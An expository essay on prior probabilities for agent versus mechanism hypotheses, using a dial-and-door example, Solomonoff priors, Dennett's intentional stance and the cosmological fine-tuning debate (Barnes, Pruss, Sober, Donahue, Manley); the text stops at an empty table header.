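# Prior probabilities for agents and for parameter values

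## What does it mean to give an agent a probability?

A prior probability, or prior, is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. Two kinds of hypothesis often compete to explain the same observation. An agent hypothesis is the claim that something produced what people observe by acting on its goals. A parameter hypothesis is the claim that a fixed law or mechanism with some numerical setting produced it, with no goal involved. A hiker who finds seven stones in a straight line might think that somebody laid them out to mark a path, or that a stream dropped them in a line by accident because of the current's speed and direction. Physicists and philosophers argue over a similar pair of explanations for the constants of nature, some of which seem to lie in the narrow range that allows life.

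The two kinds of hypothesis require different probabilities. For the stream, the hiker needs a probability distribution over speeds and directions of the current, and can then work out the chance of a straight line. For the path-marker, the hiker needs three probabilities: that somebody was there, that they wanted to mark a path (people do many other things with stones), and that they were able to. Hikers know roughly how often other hikers mark paths, but nobody has comparable records for unfamiliar kinds of agents, and most of the dispute is about the priors for those agents.

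### How evidence changes a prior

Bayes' theorem determines how a prior should change given the evidence. It uses the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The word is misleading because in ordinary English a likely hypothesis is one that is probably true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) illustrates the difference with US deaths in 2000. About 57 percent of the Americans who died that year were 75 or older, and about 8 percent of the Americans who were 75 or older died. If the hypothesis is that a randomly chosen American died that year, and the evidence is that the person was at least 75, the likelihood is about 57 percent. The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, called its posterior probability, is only about 8 percent.

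Comparing two hypotheses is simplest in odds, meaning the probability of one divided by the probability of the other. The Bayes factor is the likelihood of the first divided by the likelihood of the second, and the rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

A Bayes factor of 10 multiplies any prior odds by 10, so a hypothesis can remain improbable. For example, odds of one to a million become one to a hundred thousand.

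Agent and parameter hypotheses both leave details open. A stream can run at many speeds, and a person can have many purposes. Such a hypothesis has a separate likelihood for each way of filling in the details, and its overall likelihood is the average of these, weighted by how probable each way was beforehand. Statisticians call this average the marginal likelihood. If E is the evidence, H the hypothesis and θ the open details, then

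$$p(E \mid H) = \int p(E \mid \theta, H)\, p(\theta \mid H)\, d\theta$$

*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) explains that the averaging itself penalizes complexity, because a hypothesis that spreads its prior over many details that fit the evidence badly gets a low average. The penalty is easy to estimate for a numerical parameter. According to *Bayesian inference* (2024), marginal likelihoods are roughly inversely proportional to the range of values that the prior allows. Doubling the range roughly halves the marginal likelihood if no more of the values fit the evidence than before.

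So the prior over details is part of the hypothesis. Two people who both believe that "a stream did it", but who expect different currents, hold different hypotheses with different likelihoods. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) treats the prior this way and describes the usual precaution of recomputing the Bayes factor under a range of priors to see how much it changes. The marginal likelihood stays highly sensitive to the prior even when the data are strong, so some statisticians refuse to use it to compare models.

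Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides them into subjective Bayesians, who permit any coherent prior, and objective Bayesians, who also want priors to be free from bias. Objective Bayesians usually rely on some version of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. The example below applies this principle to the settings of a dial and to the goals of an agent.

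### The dial and the door

A dial has 1,000 settings, and exactly one of them opens a door. Someone finds the dial at that setting. Suppose the prior probability that an agent was at the dial is 1/100. If there was no agent, the dial came to rest at random, with probability 1/1,000 for each setting. If there was an agent, it had one of 20 equally likely goals. One of these was to open the door, and an agent with that goal always chooses the right setting. An agent with any other goal leaves the dial at a random setting.

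Under chance, then, the likelihood is 0.001. For the agent, averaging over the 20 goals gives

1/20 × 1 + 19/20 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 + 0.00095 = 0.05095

The Bayes factor is 0.05095 / 0.001, or about 51. The prior odds for an agent are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 50.95 / 99, or about 0.51, and the posterior probability is about 0.34. Chance is still roughly twice as probable as an agent, even though it would produce this result only once in a thousand tries. The probability that an agent was there and wanted the door open is 0.333. The remaining 0.006 is the probability that an agent with some other goal was there and left the dial at the right setting by luck.

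The same calculation works for other numbers. N is the number of settings, g is the probability that an agent would want the door open, and a is the probability that an agent with that goal succeeds. If an agent that fails leaves the dial at a random setting, the Bayes factor is 1 + g × a × (N − 1). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Likelihood with an agent | Likelihood without one | Bayes factor | Posterior for an agent |
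|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 0.05095 | 0.001 | 51 | 0.34 |
| Prior for an agent is 1/1,000 | 0.05095 | 0.001 | 51 | 0.049 |
| Agent succeeds half the time | 0.02598 | 0.001 | 26 | 0.21 |
| 200 equally likely goals | 0.005995 | 0.001 | 6 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 settings on the dial | 0.050095 | 0.0001 | 501 | 0.83 |
| One chance in ten that the dial has notches | 0.05095 | 0.0109 | 4.7 | 0.045 |

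A finer dial makes finding it at the door's setting stronger evidence of an agent, but only if the probability of the goal stays the same. If the agent has 1,000 equally likely goals, each requiring a different setting, its likelihood is 1/1,000, the same as that of chance. The Bayes factor is then 1, so finding the dial at the door's setting is no evidence of an agent.

The last row of the table changes the distribution over settings when nobody has touched the dial. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the dial always drops into one of ten equally likely notches, one of which is the door's setting. The likelihood without an agent becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, almost eleven times what it was. This modest doubt about the mechanism weakens the case for an agent slightly more than a tenfold increase in the number of goals does. Anyone who argues for an agent from a surprising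 value therefore has to defend two distributions, one over goals and one over values.

### Description length and the universal prior

The 1/100 in the example was an assumption. For a real room, one could count how often people come in and touch things. Where no such count exists, one proposal is to derive the prior from complexity.

The description length of a thing, usually called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen computer. A string of a million zeros has a short description because a small loop prints it. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes that for most strings, the shortest program is about as long as the string itself. The universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten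 bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of its weight. If a computer takes its program from coin tosses, each program's weight is the probability that it comes up. A particular 20-bit program, for example, comes up with probability 2 to the minus 20. Solomonoff asked how probable a given output is when programs are random in this way.

Description lengths and probabilities are two notations for the same thing. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that simplicity is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution. In the dial example, prior odds of 1 to 99 put the agent hypothesis 6.6 bits behind, and the Bayes factor of 51 adds 5.7 bits in its favor. It ends about one bit behind, which matches the odds of two to one against it found above.

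Everything here depends on the chosen computer. The invariance theorem limits this dependence: description lengths on two universal computers differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. But the constant can be large, and Sterkenburg observes that for one particular string, a suitable choice of computers can make the difference as big as one likes. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates this with two machines. On a "natural" machine, a string of all zeros is simpler than a string of zeros followed by ones. On a "gruesome" one, the order is reversed, and the theory does not rule out the gruesome machine. Defenders of the approach reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. This helps somewhat when a forecaster has a long sequence of data, but it helps little with the dial, where there is one observation and the agent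 loses by a single bit. Switching to a computer that shortened the agent's description by two bits would reverse the result.

### Two readings of "there is an agent"

In the dial example, 0.34 is the probability that somebody was in the room. This is the existence reading, in which "there is an agent" is a claim about what the world contains.

A second reading comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considered a person playing chess against a computer and asked how the person could predict its moves. From what he called the physical stance, one traces the electrical state of the machine through to the printed move, which is possible in principle and hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one follows the program and assumes that nothing breaks. The best chess computers were already too complicated for that, even for their designers. What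 remained was the intentional stance: assume that the machine will make the most rational move, given its goals, its constraints and the information it has, and work out what that move is. The recipe resembles the list of things an agent hypothesis needs, with the agent's information as an extra item. (In the dial example, an agent that wanted the door open but did not know the right setting would count as one that fails.)

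Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim that the computer really has them. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts if assuming it behaves rationally is useful in predicting it. On this predictive reading, "there is an agent" means that the intentional stance is the best way to predict the system.

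Describing a system as an agent is more useful for some systems than for others. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, contrast the agent description, which names the function a system optimises, with the device description, which gives a direct rule from inputs to outputs. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws give its parabolic path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the temperature is below the command" and "keep the temperature close to the command" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays go at a high level even without searching ahead, is much simpler to describe as an agent that wants to win at go than as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

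The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted the goal-based description to do more than fit the facts. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he gives the case of an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different stimuli. The goal unites these behaviours, but a physiologist would probably find nothing else they have in common that isn't also found in behaviour unrelated to food. That is a reasonable test, and it counts against the thermostat, because one simple mechanism already explains every time the heating switches on or off.

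The two readings can give different answers about the same dial. Suppose a spring returns the dial to the setting that opens the door whenever someone moves it. The description "it wants the door open" predicts every position correctly, yet there is no agent in the burglar's sense. The description fails only when a locksmith changes which setting opens the door and the spring keeps returning the dial to the old one. The opposite case is the agent with one of the other 19 goals. It was in the room, but the intentional stance is useless for predicting where it left the dial.

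A probability also means something different on each reading. On the existence reading, it concerns a matter of fact, so someone who assigns 0.99 to there being an agent when there is none has made a bad estimate. For Dennett, the decision to adopt the intentional stance is pragmatic and "not intrinsically right or wrong", and a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it. It is not obvious that a choice of strategy can have a prior. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing how well the two kinds of description account for a system's behaviour, which gives a probability of agency relative to an observer. Observers with different background knowledge may get different probabilities from the same behaviour without being mistaken.

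Whether someone set the constants of physics is a question for the existence reading, because there is a single set of values and no further behaviour from the supposed designer to predict. The objection that an agent is too complex to be a probable explanation also depends on the reading, because each reading measures the complexity of something different. AlphaGo's network, with all its internal parts, is enormously complex, but the goal that predicts its moves is short. The reading also matters when two different goals, each paired with its own pattern of mistakes, would lead to the same behaviour. On the predictive reading, only convenience can decide between them, whereas on the existence reading at most one is the agent's actual goal. For AI systems, tests of behaviour bear most directly on the predictive claim. Whether a trained network contains a goal that will keep steering it in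 untested situations is a question about existence, and answering it takes more than a good record of prediction.

Both readings need a goal prior, a probability distribution over what the agent wants. Orseau and colleagues use the predictive reading throughout, but they still had to decide how probable each goal was before they looked at any behaviour. In their experiments, they listed four goals and gave them equal weight.

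## Can a probability distribution be put on an unknown constant?

The dial had 1,000 settings, so it was easy to say how probable each one was if nobody had touched it. This is harder for constants of nature, which physicists have to measure because no equation gives their values. Logically, many of them could have been any number.

The standard models of particle physics and cosmology have 31 of these constants, counting a few numbers that describe the early universe. Physicists can keep the equations, change the numbers and work out what sort of universe would result. According to *Cosmological fine-tuning* (Lewis, Barnes and Goff, 2025), almost all the alternatives would be far simpler than the actual universe and would contain nothing complex enough to be alive. A constant is fine-tuned for life when only a tiny part of the values it could have had would permit life. The term does not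 imply that anyone tuned it.

Two constants matter most in what follows. The first is the Higgs vacuum expectation value (the "Higgs value"). Doubling it would double the masses of electrons, quarks and other elementary particles. If it were too large, protons and neutrons would not stick together, and hydrogen would be the only element. If it were too small, the proton in a hydrogen atom would capture the electron and turn into a neutron, so there would be no atoms.

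The second is the cosmological constant, which behaves like an energy of empty space and makes the universe expand faster and faster. A large positive value would have thinned matter out before anything could form, and a large negative one would have made the universe collapse almost at once. Estimates from quantum theory are about 10¹²⁰ times larger than the value astronomers measure.

All of this concerns what would happen if the constants were different. Showing that the actual values were improbable also requires a probability distribution over the values, just as the hiker needed one over the speeds of the stream.

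### When the range has no end

*Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument* (McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup, 2001) and *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, 2005) object that the obvious distribution does not exist. Suppose a constant K can be any positive number and nothing favors one value over another. By the principle of indifference, every interval of length one should have the same probability, p. The intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on cover every possibility, so their probabilities must add up to one. But they add up to infinity if p is greater than zero, and to zero if p is zero. No value of p works, so the distribution is not normalizable.

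One could try to avoid this problem by capping the range at some large number and then raising the cap indefinitely. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, uses an example in which life requires K to be between 8.0 and 20.2. If K cannot exceed a million, the probability of this is 12.2 / 1,000,000, and it shrinks toward zero as the cap rises. But the same happens to every other finite interval. If life only required K to be between one ten-billionth and ten billion, nobody would be impressed, but the limiting probability would still be zero. McGrew and colleagues conclude that the argument from a narrow range is no better than this "coarse-tuning" argument, which seems absurd.

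The zeros also cause trouble in Bayes' theorem, because a Bayes factor with zero in the denominator is undefined. Colyvan and colleagues therefore consider whether a smaller range of possible values would help. The philosopher John Leslie had compared fine-tuning to a bullet that hits a lone fly on a large empty area of a wall. He argued that the hit suggests a marksman even if flies cover a more distant part of the wall. On this view, only the values near the actual one matter. If the range is too small, however, the life-permitting values fill most of it, and if it is infinite, their probability is zero. Colyvan and colleagues see no non-arbitrary way to choose the range, and remark that the choice seems to need fine-tuning too.

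### Living with zero

Pruss has two replies, and the first is to accept the coarse-tuning argument. If K had to be below 1,000, the probability of its falling between 8.0 and 20.2 would be 1.22 percent. If K could also be larger than 1,000, that probability should be lower. The same reasoning applies to any finite interval, however wide.

He supports this with the example of a bomb that will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more probable than any other. People on Earth have nothing to fear from it. Suppose a bet pays a dollar unless the bomb goes off within a thousand miles of Earth, in which case the bettor loses a hundred dollars. A bettor who learned that the explosion would be within 10¹⁰⁰ miles should take the bet, since a thousand miles is a negligible part of that distance, and one who learned that it would be farther away would be certain to win. Since the bet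 is good either way, it should also be good for someone who has learned neither.

Pruss's second reply is to give up countable additivity, the rule that caused the contradiction. Under this rule, the probability that one of a sequence of mutually exclusive possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities, even when the sequence is infinite. Pruss would keep the rule for finite sequences only. Ordinary probability theory already makes an exception for larger infinities. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being any particular number, although it is certain to be one of them. He thinks that whatever makes the rule attractive for infinite sequences applies equally to these larger infinities, where the rule is false. Without countable additivity, there is a uniform distribution over all the positive numbers, and it gives every finite interval probability zero.

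This is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. Let J and K be two unrelated constants that both have this distribution. Whatever J turns out to be, only a finite interval lies below it, so K is certain to be larger. By the same reasoning, whatever K turns out to be, J is certain to be larger. To avoid the contradiction, one has to stop reasoning case by case when there are infinitely many cases. (Pruss's bettor has only two, so that argument survives.)

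A different problem worries Pruss more, and he admits that he cannot solve it. Physicists who write a law with the constant K could just as well write it with another constant,

$$C = e^{-K}$$

which is always between 0 and 1. A uniform distribution over C is perfectly normalizable. It gives a probability of 0.0003 to K's being between 8.0 and 20.2, and a probability of almost exactly one to the coarse-tuned range. So the absurd argument disappears, and the argument from the narrow range survives with an ordinary small number. But the number is an accident of the units. If physicists measured K in units 13 times as large and defined C in the same way, the probability of the same life-permitting range would be 0.33.

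The principle of indifference therefore gives no answer until someone chooses the variable to apply it to. Pruss suggests that the simplest form of the law might determine the choice, though he does not find this very satisfactory. This approach would also bring back the previous section's problem that simplicity depends on the language used to measure it.

### A range taken from physics

*A Reasonable Little Question* (Barnes, 2020) tries to get both the range and the shape of the distribution from physics. Barnes points out that a fundamental constant exists only as part of a theory, and that the theory stops making sense for some values. For example, a single particle with the Planck mass would be its own black hole, and physicists have no accepted theory that covers both black holes and quantum particles. Within the standard models, the Higgs value therefore has to be between zero and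 the Planck mass, and the cosmological constant has similar limits in both directions. Some other constants are pure numbers with no upper limit. Physicists usually expect these to be around one, so Barnes gives half the probability to values below one and half to values above it, with less and less probability further away. A distribution that tapers off like this can be normalized even over an infinite range.

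He then looks for limits that life places on each constant. He uses the ones in the table and leaves out many others, either because they would add little or because the physics is too uncertain.

| Constant | Values that permit life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological constant, divided by the Planck density | Between about −10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Square of the Higgs value, divided by the square of the Planck mass | Between 6 × 10⁻³⁵ and 10⁻³³ | 10⁻³³ |
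| Three numbers that fix the masses of the up quark, down quark and electron relative to the Higgs value | Below 3 × 10⁻⁵, 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ |

The first two rows use flat distributions between the Planck limits. In the third, Barnes ignores the lower limits and treats the numbers as uniform between 0 and 1, which can only make the result larger than his own tapering distribution would. The product of the three upper limits is 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 10⁻¹³. Assuming the constants are independent, he multiplies the three rows and gets 10⁻¹³⁶ as an upper limit on the probability of a universe that permits life, if nothing chose the constants. He offers 10⁻¹²³ instead for anyone who distrusts the pure numbers in the last row.

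Some of his choices favor the other side. With a cosmological constant at his limit, the universe would stop forming structures after one second, so the true limit for life must be much tighter. He also leaves out the neutrino masses, which would have contributed another factor of 10⁻³³. He does so mainly because physicists are still uncertain how neutrinos get their mass, and he wants the estimate to rest on settled physics. Including the masses would also have required a separate lump of probability at zero, because life could exist with massless neutrinos and a continuous distribution gives that value probability zero, however physically plausible it is.

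Colyvan and colleagues had anticipated this approach and thought it better than the usual versions of the argument. They agreed that physical laws might limit a constant's values, but insisted that the shape of the distribution within those limits would still need a separate argument. They added that if a distribution makes the actual value extremely improbable, that is also a reason to doubt the distribution.

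### The Higgs value under different priors

The Higgs value shows how much the shape matters. Let x be the square of the Higgs value divided by the square of the Planck mass, so that x is between 0 and 1 and life requires it to be between 6 × 10⁻³⁵ and 10⁻³³. Barnes mentions a family of distributions with the density

$$p(x) = (a+1)\,x^{a}, \qquad a > -1$$

The number a controls how much of the probability lies near zero. The probability of the life-permitting range is then

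$$P = (10^{-33})^{a+1} - (6 \times 10^{-35})^{a+1}$$

If a is 0, the distribution is flat in the square of the Higgs value, which is Barnes's choice. If a is −1/2, it is flat in the Higgs value itself. As a approaches −1, the distribution approaches one that is flat in the logarithm, which gives every tenfold range the same probability. A distribution exactly flat in the logarithm needs a smallest permitted value of x, labelled the cut-off in the table.

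| Prior | Probability of the life-permitting range |
|---|---|
| Flat in the square of the Higgs value (a = 0) | 9.4 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Flat in the Higgs value (a = −0.5) | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| a = −0.9 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Flat in the logarithm, cut-off at 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.020 |
| Flat in the logarithm, cut-off at 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.010 |

The limits on the Higgs value and the laws of physics are the same in every row, yet the probability ranges from about one in 10³³ to one in 50. Barnes has published figures that match the first two rows. His 2020 paper gives 10⁻³³, while Lewis and colleagues, including Barnes, describe the permitted range of the Higgs value as less than one part in 10¹⁶ of what the theory allows, which agrees with the second row (whose figure would be 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ without the lower limit). Neither figure is a mistake, since the first is a ratio of squares and the second is not, but as probabilities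 they differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

Barnes rejects the logarithm because the Higgs value could be zero, and there are infinitely many powers of ten between zero and any positive number. The distribution therefore cannot be normalized without a cut-off, which would be a new number that the theory does not contain. This is a good objection, and the cosmological constant makes it stronger. Moving the cut-off closer to zero makes the life-permitting range of the Higgs value less probable, because that range stops short of zero. The same change makes the permitted range of the cosmological constant more probable, because that range includes zero. Its probability is 0.25 with a cut-off at 10⁻¹²⁰ and 0.9 with a cut-off at 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

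But rejecting the logarithmic prior does not establish the flat one, because every other member of the family can also be normalized without a cut-off. Barnes says the choice among them makes no significant difference to fine-tuning unless a is very close to −1, yet changing a from 0 to −0.9 makes the life-permitting range about 10²⁹ times more probable.

With logarithmic priors and a cut-off at 10⁻¹²⁰ for all five constants, the combined probability would be about 7 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻¹³⁶. That is still small. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) says the argument needs only the claim that fine-tuning is much less probable by chance than on some other hypothesis, not exact figures. He treats these probabilities as degrees of support, with no random process behind them. This is a fair point, but the size of the figure still matters. If the probability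 by chance is one in a million, a rival hypothesis can have a prior low enough to cancel its advantage in likelihood, which is hardly possible if the probability is 10⁻¹³⁶. When the rival is a designer, its likelihood also depends on how probable it is that a designer would want life.

### Does physics supply the prior?

Barnes responds to doubts about his distributions by saying that physicists cannot do without them. To measure a constant by Bayesian methods, they need a prior for it. To find out how well a theory with unknown constants predicts some data, they have to average over the possible values of the constants, which gives the marginal likelihood described in the previous section. If no distribution over the constants were legitimate, he argues, these ordinary calculations would be illegitimate too.

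The comparison is weaker than it looks. Suppose an experiment measures the Higgs value to one part in a million. A prior that is flat in the Higgs value, in its square or in its logarithm is nearly constant over such a narrow interval, so all three give practically the same answer, and physicists don't need to choose the prior carefully. In the fine-tuning argument, no data reduce the prior's influence in this way, and the probability of a life-permitting universe is simply the amount of prior probability inside the permitted range. Comparing whole theories by their marginal likelihoods is a closer parallel, but, as the previous section explained, that method is often criticized for its sensitivity to the prior.

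Some probabilities in physics have a better foundation. To predict the behavior of a gas in a sealed box, physicists give equal weight to equal volumes in the space of its possible states. They can justify this without the principle of indifference, because the molecules keep moving and colliding until hardly any trace remains of how the gas started. The method would fail for a gas just released into one corner. No known process shuffles the constants of nature in a similar way.

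For the Higgs value, Barnes argues from the quantum correction to the square of the Higgs mass, which grows with the square of the highest energy at which the theory applies. If that energy is the Planck scale, the correction is so large that the original term in the equations has to cancel it to about 34 digits to leave the mass that physicists measure. Barnes takes corrections of this size to show that the Planck scale is the natural scale for the Higgs value, and that a prior flat in the square of the Higgs value best represents what physicists know.

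Physicists say that a theory with such a delicate cancellation lacks naturalness, a word they use in two senses. In the first sense, a theory is natural if what happens at ordinary energies does not depend on fine details of what happens at extremely high ones. Physicists can check this for a single theory by varying its constants. In the second sense, a theory is natural if its constants are typical of all the theories that could have been true. Judging this requires a list of the possible theories and a probability distribution over them, and nobody has either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning* also distinguishes naturalness from fine-tuning for life, describing naturalness as an absence of fine-tuning "in a rather different sense".

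A theory can be natural in one sense but not the other. Supersymmetry is a proposed extension of the standard model in which every kind of particle has a partner of another kind. If the partners were light enough, their effects would remove the need for the delicate cancellation, so the theory would be natural in the first sense. Physicists still disagree about whether such theories are common or rare among the possible ones.

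Barnes's estimate needs the second sense, because 123 of its 136 powers of ten come from the Higgs value and the cosmological constant. The cancellation shows only that the theory is sensitive. To conclude that the cancellation is improbable, one must also assume that the two large terms are unrelated, so they would cancel only by luck. That may be a reasonable guess about the origin of the terms, but the standard model leaves their origin open.

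The remaining factor of 10⁻¹³ has a similar weakness. Barnes expects pure numbers to be around one, and cites a rule by the physicist Gerard 't Hooft in support. The rule makes an exception for numbers that would give the theory an additional symmetry if they were exactly zero. The three numbers in Barnes's estimate are of this kind, so the rule allows them to be very small.

### Bernoulli and the planets

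In 1734 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli made a calculation of the same type about the solar system. The orbits of the six planets known at the time lie almost in one plane, and no two of them are tilted against each other by more than 6°54′. Bernoulli asked how probable this would be by chance. An angle of 6°54′ is about one thirteenth of 90 degrees, so if every tilt up to 90 degrees is equally probable, the probability that five orbits all lie this close to the sixth is

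$$\left(\frac{1}{13}\right)^5 = \frac{1}{371{,}293}$$

or odds of 371,292 to 1 against. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the choice of variable. Instead of making every angle of tilt equally probable, Bernoulli could have made every direction in space equally probable for the axis of an orbit. Small tilts are then much rarer, for the same reason that there is less land within seven degrees of a pole than within seven degrees of the equator on a globe that is all land. Each orbit would have about one chance in 138 of lying so close to the reference orbit, and all five together would have about one in 50 billion.

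Bernoulli correctly concluded that the arrangement was not due to chance, and either calculation supports that conclusion. Isaac Newton had attributed the same regularity to an intelligent being. Bernoulli instead proposed a speculative physical mechanism, which astronomers no longer accept. They now think that the planets formed from a rotating disk of gas and dust around the young Sun, which is why they orbit in nearly the same plane and in the same direction. Both calculations had assumed that the orbits were independent, but the disk gave them a common cause.

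Bernoulli could have allowed for this without knowing anything about disks. If he had given a probability of only 1 percent to the existence of some unknown mechanism that reliably lines up the orbits, the likelihood of the arrangement without a designer would have been at least 0.01, about 3,700 times his figure. The notches on the dial have the same effect.

Barnes considers the corresponding possibility that some deeper law makes life-permitting values of the constants probable. He replies that a deeper law might just as well require even more fine-tuning, and that the two possibilities cancel out. They do not cancel out in a marginal likelihood, because it is an average of probabilities. Suppose that two equally probable deeper laws would give life probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻¹⁷². In powers of ten, these are equally far from 10⁻¹³⁶, but their average is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰¹. The less favorable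 law contributes practically nothing, and a third law that made life likely would dominate the average even if its own probability were tiny.

His better reply is that physicists have tried many alternative laws and have never found one that permits life without fine-tuning. This is a reason to give such laws a low prior. It also explains why he holds the current laws fixed and answers a smaller question, about the constants alone, hoping that the answer to the larger one is similar. But for a figure like 10⁻¹³⁶ to apply to the larger question, the probability that some unknown law makes life likely would have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁶, and a few decades of unsuccessful searching cannot justify that much confidence.

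## Can we say what an unknown agent would probably do?

Suppose 10⁻¹³⁶ really is the probability of a life-permitting universe if nobody chose the constants. Calculating a Bayes factor also requires the probability of such a universe if somebody did choose them. In the dial example, one agent in 20 wanted the door open, by assumption, but nobody has a comparable figure for agents who choose the constants of physics.

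The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that an agent hypothesis has no likelihood until it includes something about the agent's goals and abilities. For example, the hypothesis that somebody designed a watch gives no definite probability to the watch having a touchscreen. A watchmaker in 1505 could not have included one, but a designer at Apple in 2015 very probably would have.

The obvious remedy is to add that the designer wanted life, which Sober considers circular. The only evidence for that goal is that the universe contains life and that a designer made it, and the argument was supposed to establish that a designer made it. The same remedy would also work for any other universe, since one could add that the designer of a universe containing only hydrogen wanted hydrogen.

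The objection doesn't apply to human artefacts, because there is independent evidence about their makers. An archaeologist who finds a sharpened flint already knows that people need to cut things and can chip stone. Donahue, in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, borrows an example about a poker dealer who deals himself three royal flushes in a row, in hearts, diamonds and spades. If he shuffles before each hand, the probability of those three hands is about 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Any other three particular hands are just as improbable, but weak hands wouldn't make the other players suspect him of cheating. They suspect him because they know which hands win at poker, and someone who didn't know the rules would have no reason to suspect him.

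### One reason among many

Barnes thinks that very little needs to be known about the designer's goals. He divides the hypothesis G, that God exists and created a universe, into n cases, one for each possible primary reason for creating it. In the first case, G₁, the reason was to create physical life. The last case covers every reason not on the list, as well as having no reason at all. If U is the existence of a life-permitting universe, its likelihood is the average over the cases:

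$$p(U \mid G) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(U \mid G_i)\, p(G_i \mid G)$$

An omnipotent God who wants life will get it, so the likelihood in the first case is one. Barnes then makes the least favorable assumption about the other cases, that none of them produces life even as a side effect. The overall likelihood of life therefore equals the probability of the first reason. Someone with no idea what God's reasons would be should treat all n of them alike, which gives the first a probability of 1/n.

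Barnes denies that there are close to 10¹³⁶ reasons as plausible as creating life. Even with a trillion such reasons, the Bayes factor would be 10⁻¹² / 10⁻¹³⁶, or 10¹²⁴.

This answers the charge of circularity, because the goal is on the list from the start and gets only a small share of the probability. But the result still depends on the probability of life by chance. With the logarithmic priors of the previous section, that probability was about 7 × 10⁻⁷, so the argument would fail if there were more than about 1.4 million equally plausible reasons.

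### How many reasons are there?

Donahue accepts Barnes's conclusion but not his argument for it. If a reason is anything that might count in favor of an action, there are infinitely many reasons. A designer might want black holes, or exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the life-permitting range. The philosopher Philip Goff makes the same point with the strong nuclear force, whose strength is about 0.007 on a common scale. Perhaps only a strength of 0.009 would produce precisely 10⁸⁰ neutrons. The constants would then be fine-tuned for that number of neutrons, and a designer could have wanted it. Likewise, every other setting of the constants is the only one that produces some particular outcome, which a designer could have wanted.

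Neil Manson, another philosopher, instead divides the number of ways the designer could create a fine-tuned universe with life by the number of ways it could create any universe. An omnipotent designer could also make minds without bodies, keep organisms alive by miracles in a universe that would otherwise kill them, or create things no human can imagine. The number of ways to create any universe is therefore far larger than the number of ways to create a fine-tuned one with life, and nobody knows how much larger.

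The length of Barnes's list is arbitrary, yet it determines the probabilities. If the list contains only "to create life" and "anything else", life gets a probability of one half. Listing black holes separately reduces this to one third, although only the list has changed. Pruss had the same difficulty in choosing a variable for the constant K.

Barnes replies to Donahue that the other reasons count only if they are as plausible as creating life, or perhaps as simple. Donahue answers that "intelligent life" is no shorter a description than "three electrons". He adds that creating life would seem a plausible aim to a human designer, but this designer may not resemble a human at all.

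### When an agent hypothesis gains

The Bayes factor for the dial fell to exactly 1 when the agent had 1,000 equally likely goals, one for each setting. Manley, in *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory*, describes a lottery with the same structure. It has a million tickets, and the prior probability that somebody rigged the draw is 1 in 100. Jones, an ordinary person, wins. His win is a million times more probable if somebody rigged the draw for him than if it was fair. But a cheat was equally likely to rig it for any other ticket holder, so the prior probability that it was rigged for Jones was only 1 in 100 million. After he wins, that probability rises to 1 in 100 and the probability that the draw was rigged for anyone else drops to zero, so the total probability of rigging is still 1 in 100.

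It is an easy mistake to combine the prior of the general hypothesis with the likelihood of the specific one. Manley calls this retconning, after the practice of rewriting a story's past to fit a new episode. With 1,000 goals at the dial, someone might combine the 1/100 prior for an agent with the likelihood of 1 for an agent who wanted this setting, and get a posterior of 0.91 instead of the correct 0.01. Some defenders of the fine-tuning argument propose testing the hypothesis of a designer who wants life, instead of a designer in general. Donahue notes that this only moves the problem into the prior, which now has to include the probability that a designer would want life.

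The general rule is simple. Let q(s) be the probability that an agent would leave the dial at setting s, averaged over its possible goals, and let c(s) be the probability that chance would. Then

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{q(s)}{c(s)}$$

In each example in the table, every goal is for the dial to be at a particular setting, the agent always achieves its goal, and the dial is at the setting that opens the door. The prior probability of an agent is 1/100.

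| Goal prior | Probability that an agent chooses this setting | Bayes factor | Posterior for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
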